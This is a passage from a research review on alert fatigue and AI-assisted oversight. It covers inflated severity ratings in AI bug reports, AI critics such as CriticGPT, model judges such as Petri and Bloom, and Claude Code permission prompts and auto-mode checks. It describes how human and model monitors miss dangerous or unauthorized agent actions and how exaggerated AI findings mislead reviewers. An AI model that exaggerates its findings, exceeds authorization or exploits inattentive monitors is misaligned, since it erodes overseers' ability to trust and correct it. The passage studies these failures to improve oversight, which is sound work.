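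Maintainers could measure how much extra time inflated severity ratings take by keeping a simple log of each report's length, claimed severity, final verdict and the minutes each person spent on it. They would then compare real bugs of similar difficulty and length, some rated correctly and some rated too high. curl already publishes many of its reports and verdicts, so the main thing missing is a record of the minutes.

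## Studies of alert fatigue in security, medicine and aviation

Maintainers say exaggerated reports wear them down, but their accounts don't measure the effect on their attention. Researchers have measured this effect for other kinds of warning. Hospitals, air traffic control centres and network security teams have long had too many alerts, and their systems often record which ones people acted on.

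Alert fatigue can mean at least three different problems. In *overload*, more warnings arrive than a person can think about, so some get a hasty response or none. In *learned distrust*, a person expects a system's next warning to be worthless because they found most of the earlier ones to be. In *loss of vigilance*, a person stops noticing a warning because it has appeared so often, or stops looking for problems because they count on the machine to catch everything.

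Overload and distrust need different remedies. Cutting the number of warnings should relieve overload even if the remaining ones are no more accurate, but it won't restore trust unless people also see the warnings improve. Severity inflation should mainly cause distrust, though it also adds to overload whenever someone has to drop other work for a finding labeled "critical".

### What security analysts mean by a false positive

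In a security operations centre, software raises alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's network, and analysts decide which are real. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

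The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in about 1% of the alerts investigated, and another in 25%.

In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" in two senses. Some meant a *false alarm*, where nothing relevant to security had happened. One customer sold an item called a "drop table", presumably a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm about a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. Others meant a *benign trigger*, where the tool correctly detected something that the organisation had a legitimate reason for. Many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, for instance, and their tools keep reporting them.

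Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier study found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem, since they may have seen benign triggers as noise rather than mistakes. Benign triggers resemble scope mismatch in vulnerability reports, because in both cases a tool can be right about the facts and still take up people's time.

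Severity labels guide only part of this work. In the survey, 47% of respondents said they handled alerts according to the severity rating, and 58% said they relied on their knowledge of normal network activity. A severe rating also doesn't guarantee a response. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware and raised a high-risk alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool, but a single case isn't enough to tell whether the cause was distrust, overload or bad judgement.

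People can also inflate the number of alarms. Some of the centres monitor networks for paying customers, and interviewees said that analysts there pass on doubtful alarms because they are afraid of missing something, which leaves the customer to sort the real alarms from the false ones.

Security tools can produce far more alerts than there are real attacks. At the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, one monitoring tool produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, while the centre recorded 227 true attacks between 2002 and 2022. Even if all 227 had occurred between 2018 and 2022, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each attack. This isn't a false alarm rate, because one attack can set off many alerts, but nobody could read that many alerts one at a time.

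Many researchers therefore try to have software sort alerts before analysts see them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI methods for filtering, ranking, combining and explaining alerts. Researchers know less about how analysts reach their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) searched 257 documents and found little on whether analysts can justify their decisions. In a field study, they showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true problem in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct reason.

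The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alarms were real, because someone who dismissed every alarm would also score well if most were false. The missing reasons matter more for judgments of severity, because an analyst can close an alarm on a hunch, but a maintainer who tells a reporter that a "critical" flaw is minor usually has to explain why.

### Two hospitals, with and without severity tiers

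The closest test of whether good severity labels protect attention comes from drug prescribing. Hospital software warns doctors when they order a drug that may interact badly with one the patient already takes. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over the year from February 2004. Both used the same service to detect interactions, but only one varied its warnings by severity.

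*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006), an earlier study of clinics in the same health system, explains how the three tiers worked there. For a few life-threatening combinations, the software blocked the order until the clinician cancelled one of the drugs. For a moderate interaction, it interrupted the clinician, who could continue after giving a reason. For a mild one, it displayed information that needed no response. Of 16,603 alerts in those clinics, 0.4% were in the top tier, 23% in the middle and 77% at the bottom.

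AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007) reports that at the hospital that did not tier its alerts by severity, every drug interaction alert interrupted the clinician in the same way, as if all were moderate. A reviewer whose AI tool gives every finding the same label is in roughly the same position.

The study covered 71,350 drug interaction alerts and counted an alert as accepted if the clinician cancelled one of the drugs. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that tiered them by severity and 10% at the hospital that did not. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% with tiers and 34% without.

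The 100% figure doesn't measure attention, because the software left clinicians no other choice. A doctor who had stopped reading the warnings would still have had to cancel a drug. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) reports that the top tier made up only 0.2% of alerts, or about 64 of the 31,876 at the tiered hospital. If the share was similar at the other hospital, the 34% comes from only about 80 alerts.

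The middle tier gives a much better comparison because its alerts interrupted clinicians at both hospitals, and clinicians could override them. Clinicians accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital where the software sorted alerts by severity and 10% at the hospital where it didn't. The conference slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* attributes the difference to less alert fatigue, since the hospital with tiered alerts interrupted clinicians less often.

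That is plausible, but the two hospitals had different staff and patients, and the researchers didn't assign the tiers at random. Doctors at one hospital may have been more willing to change an order. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because clinicians at the tiered hospital not only saw a severity level but also faced fewer interruptions, and the software occasionally blocked an order. The result supports using accurate severity ratings to decide which alerts interrupt people, but it doesn't show that printing an accurate rating on every alert would work as well.

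Clinicians whose alerts were not tiered by severity still accepted the most severe ones more than three times as often as the moderate ones, apparently because they knew which drug combinations were dangerous. Their expertise partly made up for the missing severity labels, but they overrode about two thirds of the warnings about drugs that a patient should never take together.

### When a hospital lost its strong tiers

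Outpatient clinics at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used the three-tier system, including the blocked orders, until May 2015, when the hospital moved to a commercial records system with a much larger list of interactions. The new system also had three tiers, but they differed only in colour, icon and label. Every alert interrupted the clinician, and none blocked an order. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders.

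In March 2016 the hospital switched off the mildest alerts, which halved the interruptions from drug-interaction alerts. The table compares the hospital's acceptance rates with those that Paterno and colleagues found.

| Setting | How severity changed the alert | Most severe accepted | Moderate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered hospital, 2004–05 | Block, interruption or note on screen | 100% | 29% |
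| Untiered hospital, 2004–05 | No difference | 34% | 10% |
| Brigham clinics, old system | Block, interruption or note on screen | 100% | 29% |
| Brigham clinics, new system | Colour, icon and label only | 8% | 8% |
| Brigham clinics, mildest alerts off | Colour, icon and label only | 13% | 9% |

With the new system, clinicians accepted the alerts marked most severe hardly more often than the moderate ones. A wider top tier may be one reason. The new list put different drug combinations in that tier. For three combinations that the old system had blocked, clinicians accepted the new warnings 16–22% of the time, about twice the rate for the whole top tier. They seem to have recognised some of the truly dangerous combinations among others with the same label.

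Halving the interruptions helped only a little. The hospital compared the six months before the change with the six months after and found that acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for top-tier alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for middle-tier alerts. Both increases are too large to be chance, so overload probably played some part. But the clinics still had almost three times as many interruptions as before 2015, and clinicians who had learned to distrust the alerts might need longer to change their minds.

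The new system also differed in ways unrelated to severity. The old system showed each alert as soon as the doctor chose the drug. The new one showed alerts when the doctor signed a batch of orders, after most of the work was done, and let the doctor dismiss all of them with one click. Any of these changes could have lowered acceptance.

Another hospital got an even smaller benefit from removing milder alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers et al., 2019) compared five months before and after a Baltimore hospital stopped showing alerts of intermediate severity. Among orders that produced a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and that of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

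Even the rise from 2.1% to 3.9% may reflect the removal of intermediate alerts rather than greater attention. Clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change and 175 of 4,461 afterwards. If the earlier alerts included 4,461 severe ones, of which clinicians accepted 175, then they accepted 223 of the 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing those would raise the overall rate even if clinicians behaved the same. The Brigham figures avoid this problem because they are separated by tier.

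Severity inflation also occurs in drug warnings. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015), an expert panel reviewed the interaction alerts at one medical centre and lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent ones. The panel was looking for alerts the centre could do without, so the downgrade rate for the whole list may be lower.

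Missing context is one likely cause of inflated severity ratings in drug alerts, as it is for AI models. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* points out that the companies that supply drug interaction lists rate generic situations because they can't see each patient's condition. A clinician who overrides an alert often has that information. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, so a higher acceptance rate isn't always an improvement.

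### More reminders and repeated reminders

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated which kind of fatigue clinicians have, using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

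Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who would have accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five percentage points added to the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

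Ancker and colleagues interpret this as overload from too many uninformative alerts. But they compared clinicians' averages and did not track how each person's response changed as alerts increased. Someone who gets many reminders may also get more useless ones and reasonably distrust them. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. This difference is ambiguous too, because a doctor who had a good reason to decline a test may still have that reason when the reminder repeats.

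The study found no sign that people stop responding to a reminder just because it has been in use for a while. Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak in acceptance and then a drop. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

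Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so fatigue could hardly lower acceptance further. The warnings therefore provide little evidence about whether fatigue makes clinicians accept fewer of them.

Asking people whether they feel fatigued can also mislead. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they no longer relied on them. A maintainer who deletes AI-generated reports unread might likewise say the reports cause no trouble.

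### False alarms and trust

Researchers have long studied learned distrust of alarms in the laboratory. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people disregard a system that has often been wrong, in a 1983 book on false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied a form of partial distrust in 1995 called *probability matching*, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be real.

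Probability matching would cause reviewers to miss more severe findings. In the earlier example, only a sixth of the model's 300 "high" labels were right, so a reviewer who matched that rate would open 50 of them. If the reviewer picked at random, those 50 would include about 8 severe findings, half as many as a reviewer would find by using all the time available for 100 checks. Reviewers don't pick at random, so this is close to a worst case, but it shows how distrust can lead reviewers to check fewer findings than they have time for.

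Researchers distinguish between *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which means carrying on with other work when it doesn't. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two are independent and found that misses lowered only reliance, while false alarms lowered both. Experiments with simulated drones showed a clearer split, in which false alarms mainly worsened people's handling of system failures and misses mainly worsened their other tasks. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues) also tracked where participants looked as they used aids that were 60% reliable and prone either to false alerts or to misses. The results again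 broadly fitted the model that separates compliance from reliance.

For a reviewer, compliance means opening the findings a model rates high, and reliance means skipping the ones it rates low. A model that exaggerates will seldom rate a severe flaw low, so its low ratings may be quite safe to trust. If the asymmetry also holds for findings, reviewers will stop trusting the low ratings too, and will spend time on minor findings they could have skipped.

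Ignoring alarms can also be sensible. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As the alert gave more false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and did better on the flying task. A maintainer who discounts inflated reports may likewise get more of the project's other work done, but will occasionally leave a report of a severe flaw unread.

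### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from real air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with higher false alert rates were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

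Controllers often acted before the alert went off. They were watching the same aircraft on their own screens, so the alert mostly confirmed what they already knew. This limits what the study can show about trust, since a controller who has already changed an aircraft's course doesn't need to trust the alert. The study does suggest that frequent false alarms do little damage when people can check another good source of information in seconds.

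The false alert rate was also moderate compared with other systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. Controllers who still respond when about half of alerts are real might not respond when fewer than 1 in 100 are.

Studies also differ in which alerts they count as nuisances. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports and 91% of warnings about flying too low were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. By that method, an alert about a real conflict can count as a nuisance because the controller had already dealt with it, or perhaps because they wrongly ignored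 it. The estimates therefore aren't independent evidence of whether nuisance alerts make controllers less responsive.

### From alarms to written findings

People probably learn to distrust AI-generated findings in the same way, because trust depends mainly on how often they have found a source to be right. Software maintainers may learn this faster than doctors, because a maintainer who investigates a "critical" finding usually finds out how bad the bug was, while a doctor who overrides a warning seldom finds out whether it was correct. The curl team, for example, judged that 40 of 45 reported vulnerabilities were not vulnerabilities, which gave it good reason to discount the next batch.

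The reassuring result from air traffic control applies less well to vulnerability reports. A controller can check an alert by looking at a screen, but a maintainer may need hours or days to check a report. When checks take that long, people have more reason to judge a report by its source's reputation alone. The comparison with air traffic control is better when a finding comes with a test that the maintainer can run in a minute.

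Experience with severity tiers suggests that labels work best when they change how a finding reaches people. At Brigham, colour and wording did little while every alert still interrupted the doctor. A project could notify someone of critical findings immediately and leave minor ones in a list for later. The ratings would have to be accurate, because a model that rated most findings critical would bring back the constant interruptions. Blocking is riskier. Paterno's health system reserved it for a handful of combinations that were never safe, and an AI tool that stopped a software release at every "critical" finding would need similar accuracy.

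An alert takes a few seconds each time it appears, and its main harm is often the interruption. A finding in a written report waits in a queue, so the reader can choose when to deal with it, but then has to follow an argument that may be thousands of words long. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of the reader's workload, and cutting that number by a tenth may save less time than halving the length of each report.

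The alert studies also provide little evidence about persuasion. A drug warning typically uses fixed wording that a doctor may have seen many times. An AI model writes a new argument for each finding, explaining how the bug could plausibly lead to a disaster. A sound argument helps the reviewer judge severity without trusting the label, but a misleading one can persuade a tired reviewer to accept a rating they would not have accepted from a bare alarm. Alarm studies mostly measure how often people wrongly ignore warnings, but studies of written findings also need to measure how often people believe exaggerated claims.

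A reviewer who loses vigilance may rely too much on the model. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, discuss operators who fail to react to a problem when the computer gives no warning. Similarly, a reviewer who works only from a model's list could stop looking for flaws that aren't on it. Inflated ratings might worsen this by filling the reviewer's day with listed problems, or reduce it by reminding the reviewer that the model makes mistakes.

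An experiment could separate some of these effects by giving two groups of reviewers the same findings in the same order, one with accurate severity labels and the other with inflated ones. Half of each group would get short reports and half would get long ones. If reviewers with inflated labels missed a severe finding late in the queue despite having time to read it, distrust would be the more likely cause. If they missed it only when the reports were long, overload would be the more likely cause.

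## Experiments with AI critics as aids to human oversight

A maintainer who doubts a severity rating can run the program and look at its settings. Scalable oversight is meant for work that a person can't check so easily, such as a summary of a document too long to read. Giving that person an AI critic assumes that judging the critic's help is simpler than judging the work itself, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

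The assumption that people can check a critic's findings is safer for validity than for severity. A person who is told that a summary leaves out a character's death can find the death in the story within minutes. To judge whether the omission ruins the summary, they need to know the rest of the story, which the critic was supposed to save them from reading.

Inflated severity ratings can do harm in three ways. People start with the findings the critic calls serious and may never reach the rest. They may also accept a rating without checking it if checking takes too long. In RLHF, inflated ratings can also affect the next model, because people's judgements are used to train it. Suppose a trainer compares an answer containing one serious error with an answer containing three trivial ones, and the critic calls all four serious. The trainer will probably prefer the answer with one error. A reward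 model trained on many such choices will push the next model to avoid trivial errors and tolerate serious ones.

### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models on human-written criticisms of short summaries. They then asked labellers to find as many faults as they could in new summaries, alone or with eight criticisms from the model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide.

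Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those with help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged similar shares of the criticisms valid, 73% of the unaided ones and 71% of the aided ones.

AI assistance did change the mix of severities: the number of criticisms rose at every level, but minor ones rose most. The labellers, not the model, rated each criticism from minor to critical. Minor criticisms may have risen most partly because Saunders and colleagues made the model produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect.

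When labellers had help from an AI critic, the share of model-written summaries with at least one criticism rose from 54% to 78%, and the average quality rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower rating may be more accurate, since the aided labellers found more real faults, or it may be too low because they gave too much weight to many small criticisms. Finding out which would require a reference rating for each summary. This matters because ratings like these could be used to train the next model.

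The model's help made labellers more thorough, but they took slightly longer because they had more criticisms to write down. They edited only 15% of the model's criticisms that they used.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI moved from summaries to code two years later. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on it. The planted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for. When the researchers left them out, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics performed much worse.

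CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. It also invented many more bugs and raised many more nitpicks. A nitpick is real but trivial, and it counts as severity inflation only if the critic presents it as serious. CriticGPT's comments had no separate severity rating, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it presented nitpicks as serious.

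The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug and to include something spurious. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. It forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats. After four rounds it has 28 critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

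reward score + k × number of quoted passages

If k is 0.3, a critique with one extra comment ranks higher as long as its reward score is less than 0.3 lower. Raising k makes critiques more complete but also adds false or petty complaints. The second term counts every quoted passage equally, whether the comment concerns a data leak or a variable name, so only the reward score can give more weight to the serious one.

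The researchers could not say which setting was best for training a model. To find out, they would have had to collect separate human judgements and train a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, and warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases into people's judgements. The third harm, in which a critic that inflates severity mistrains the next model, is therefore plausible, but they did not test it.

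Contractors working with CriticGPT started from a critique it had already filled in. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's. So people can remove many of a critic's nitpicks and invented bugs when they have most of an hour for a short program, but someone with thousands of findings to review doesn't have that much time for each.

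In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Some of the difference is probably selection, because the critic picked which answers people rechecked, and some could be persuasion. Showing other reviewers the same answers without the critiques would remove the selection effect, and adding some convincing but false critiques would measure the persuasion.

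### What reviewers do with a list of problems

A critic can also narrow a person's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. Each developer reviewed some programs alone, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that the researchers presented as automated and that listed every planted problem.

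| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by the whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had then found half of the remaining problems, as they did when working alone, their final reviews would have contained about 71%, but they contained only 50%. The 71% estimate is somewhat too high because people and ChatGPT may both find the easy problems, but most developers seem to have worked through ChatGPT's list and searched little further.

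The extra length of the longer reviews came mostly from mild problems. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. Their average ratings were 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the other problems that people found, and 1.6 for the other problems that ChatGPT found. The two raters often disagreed (weighted kappa 0.32), so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. The time differences could also be due to chance, but the experiment gives no evidence that the AI reviews saved time. Even the developers with the perfect list had to read it and check it against the code.

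Current models may give reviewers less noise than the GPT-4 version in this experiment. Jin and Chen found that models rejected many correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026) repeated their test in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. In the repeated test, models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Much of the original effect therefore seems to have come from older models and mislabelled programs.

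A company's randomized trial gives better evidence about reviewers' time. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at code changes when the page displayed AI-suggested patches. In a second trial, the company hid the patches from reviewers behind an expandable link, and the slowdown disappeared. The patches were meant for the code's author, so reviewers had lost time on text they didn't need.

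When researchers ask people whether AI saves them time, the answers are more favourable. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers at BOSC, a conference on open-source software for biology. Of the 15 who answered, 10 thought an AI pre-review had saved them at least three minutes per submission. Nobody timed the reviewers, and 13 of the 28 didn't answer the survey. One reviewer read the AI's assessment only after drafting their own and then looked into the disagreements. Tufano and colleagues recommend that order because it keeps the AI's list from steering the person's search.

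In an experiment with 34 software engineers, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that longer explanations increased reported trust in an AI reviewer, but people who reported more trust weren't more likely to follow its advice. A study of inflated severity ratings should therefore record reviewers' decisions as well as their reported trust.

People may also accept a criticism because they don't have time to check it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One thought a criticism of a paper's code was correct but admitted not having read all the code. Another was impressed that the AI had examined the code at all, since doing so would take too much time. An AI critic is most useful in cases like these, but they are also where an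 exaggerated claim is most likely to go unchallenged.

OpenAI took the reviewer's time into account when it designed its own code review tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accept that the tool will miss some bugs, because developers stop using a noisy one. They want it to show the findings with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

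The more severe a problem is, the more time a comment about it should save. Suppose a comment on a confusing name is 95% likely to be right, would save 5 minutes later and takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm would waste another 10. Its value is 4.75 − 10 − 0.5 = −5.75 minutes, so the tool should leave it out. If the model overestimates the time saved as an hour, the calculated value rises to +46.5 minutes and the tool shows the comment to the developer. A tool can be right about nearly every problem and still waste people's time by overrating how severe the problems are.

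In practice, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. This suggests that many comments were worth reading, but it is weak evidence of how severe the problems were, since a developer may fix a trivial one because the fix takes seconds. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

### Models that score other models' behaviour

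AI companies use models to look for bugs and for misconduct by other models. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model holds a staged conversation with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, and Anthropic says people review the most concerning transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The tests in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) produced 362 transcripts for each model, and three judges scored each transcript. Few people would read them all, so the judges' scores largely determine which transcripts people read.

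*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a related tool for measuring one chosen behaviour, includes the most relevant comparison with human readers. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand from 1 to 10 and had 11 models score them too. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect inflation. A model that gave 3, 5, 7 and 9 to four transcripts that people scored 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have a perfect rank correlation. Bloom counts a behaviour as present at a score of 7 or more, so that model would report it in two of the four transcripts, and people in only one.

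Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. They examined the transcripts that the model scored low and people scored high, or the reverse, and found no systematic error. This is mildly reassuring, but there were few such transcripts, smaller errors could still be biased in one direction, and the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and one other model.

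Model judges err in different directions on other kinds of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) compared a judge of AI agents' replies with pairs of human raters. The judge matched 92 of the 96 verdicts on which both raters agreed and was too strict on the other four. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a paper on an AI platform for analysing brain scans, checked 272 scores and confirmed 96% of them. The other scores were each off by one step on the scale and tended to be too strict.

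The panel of judges in *TraceDance* (2026) was too lenient. People and the panel each decided whether AI agents had passed tests of particular behaviours, and they agreed 81% of the time. The published percentages imply that people gave a pass in 28 of 168 ratings, while the panel's verdicts would have given 38 passes. A judge that failed every agent would have been useless, but it would have agreed with people 83% of the time.

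Severity ratings also depend on which model is the judge. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of coding agents at work. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give severe ratings, while Claude Sonnet and Opus were more conservative. If a company alerts people to everything above a fixed score, replacing the judge could change the number of alerts even if the agents behaved as before. In vulnerability searches, Claude rated severity higher than maintainers did, so a model that rates conservatively on one task may still inflate severity on another.

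Small human checks leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person read ten transcripts for each of three judges without seeing the judges' verdicts. The person agreed with one judge on 7 of 10, and the paper attributes the disagreements to the person misreading the instructions. Even without that problem, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35% to 93%.

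### Approving what an agent wants to do

Permission prompts show how people behave when a system repeatedly requires their judgement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require its user's approval before it runs a command. Most of these commands are harmless, but the prompts look much alike, as an AI critic's findings would if they all had the same severity rating.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Neither figure measures attention well, because a careful user would also approve nearly all harmless commands, and people may reject a plan because they want something else.

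In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the result to support a feature that replaces most prompts with a model's decision. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is large, and it fits the finding that clinicians who get more reminders accept fewer of them. Although tired clinicians dismissed warnings and the testers let the agent go ahead, both groups seem to have chosen whichever answer let them get on with their work.

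Many users also avoid the question. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

### Can a second model absorb the excess?

Inflated findings would do less harm if a second model removed them before they reached a person. Claude Code's automatic mode works in roughly this way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking commands, and a slower second check reviews only what the first one blocked. The second check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% in real use by Anthropic's staff. When an action is wrongly blocked, the agent can usually try again without the user having to do anything.

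The objection is therefore partly right, but the second check also let more dangerous actions through. In a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action.

This test was also an easy one for the second check. Both checks read the same input and differed only in the final instruction. The first check blocked too much because it was instructed to, and the second didn't have that instruction. If a model exaggerates severity because of its training, or because nobody has given it the program's default settings, a second check by the same model is likely to exaggerate too.

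In the earlier queue of 1,000 findings, the first model rates 300 "high", of which 50 are severe and 250 are mild, and the reviewer has time to check 100. Suppose a second model rechecks the 300 and keeps the "high" rating on 45 of the 50 severe ones. Like the first model, it overrates 26% of mild findings. How much the recheck helps the reviewer depends on whether the two models overrate the same mild findings.

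| Second model | Findings sent to the reviewer | Severe findings the reviewer reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 17 |
| Its errors are unrelated to the first model's | 111 | 41 |
| It repeats half of the first model's errors and judges the rest independently | 203 | 22 |
| It repeats all of the first model's errors | 295 | 15 |

If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, it more than doubles the number of severe findings that the reviewer reaches. If it repeats all of the first model's errors, the reviewer does slightly worse than with no second model, because the second model has discarded five severe findings and almost nothing else.

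Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Apollo Research found that they differ in how severely they judge, but when researchers had several models score published vulnerabilities, the models tended to be wrong about the same ones. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three models scored the same audit transcripts. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, while MiniMax M2.5 had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.73 with the other two. GLM and Kimi may agree closely because both are accurate or because they share a bias, and only a comparison with human readers would show which.

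A model may also have trouble finding its own mistakes. Software practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried about AI reviewing AI-written code for this reason. At OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code, Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught more of the known problems in human-written code than in its own. However, the problems in the AI-written code may have been harder to find.

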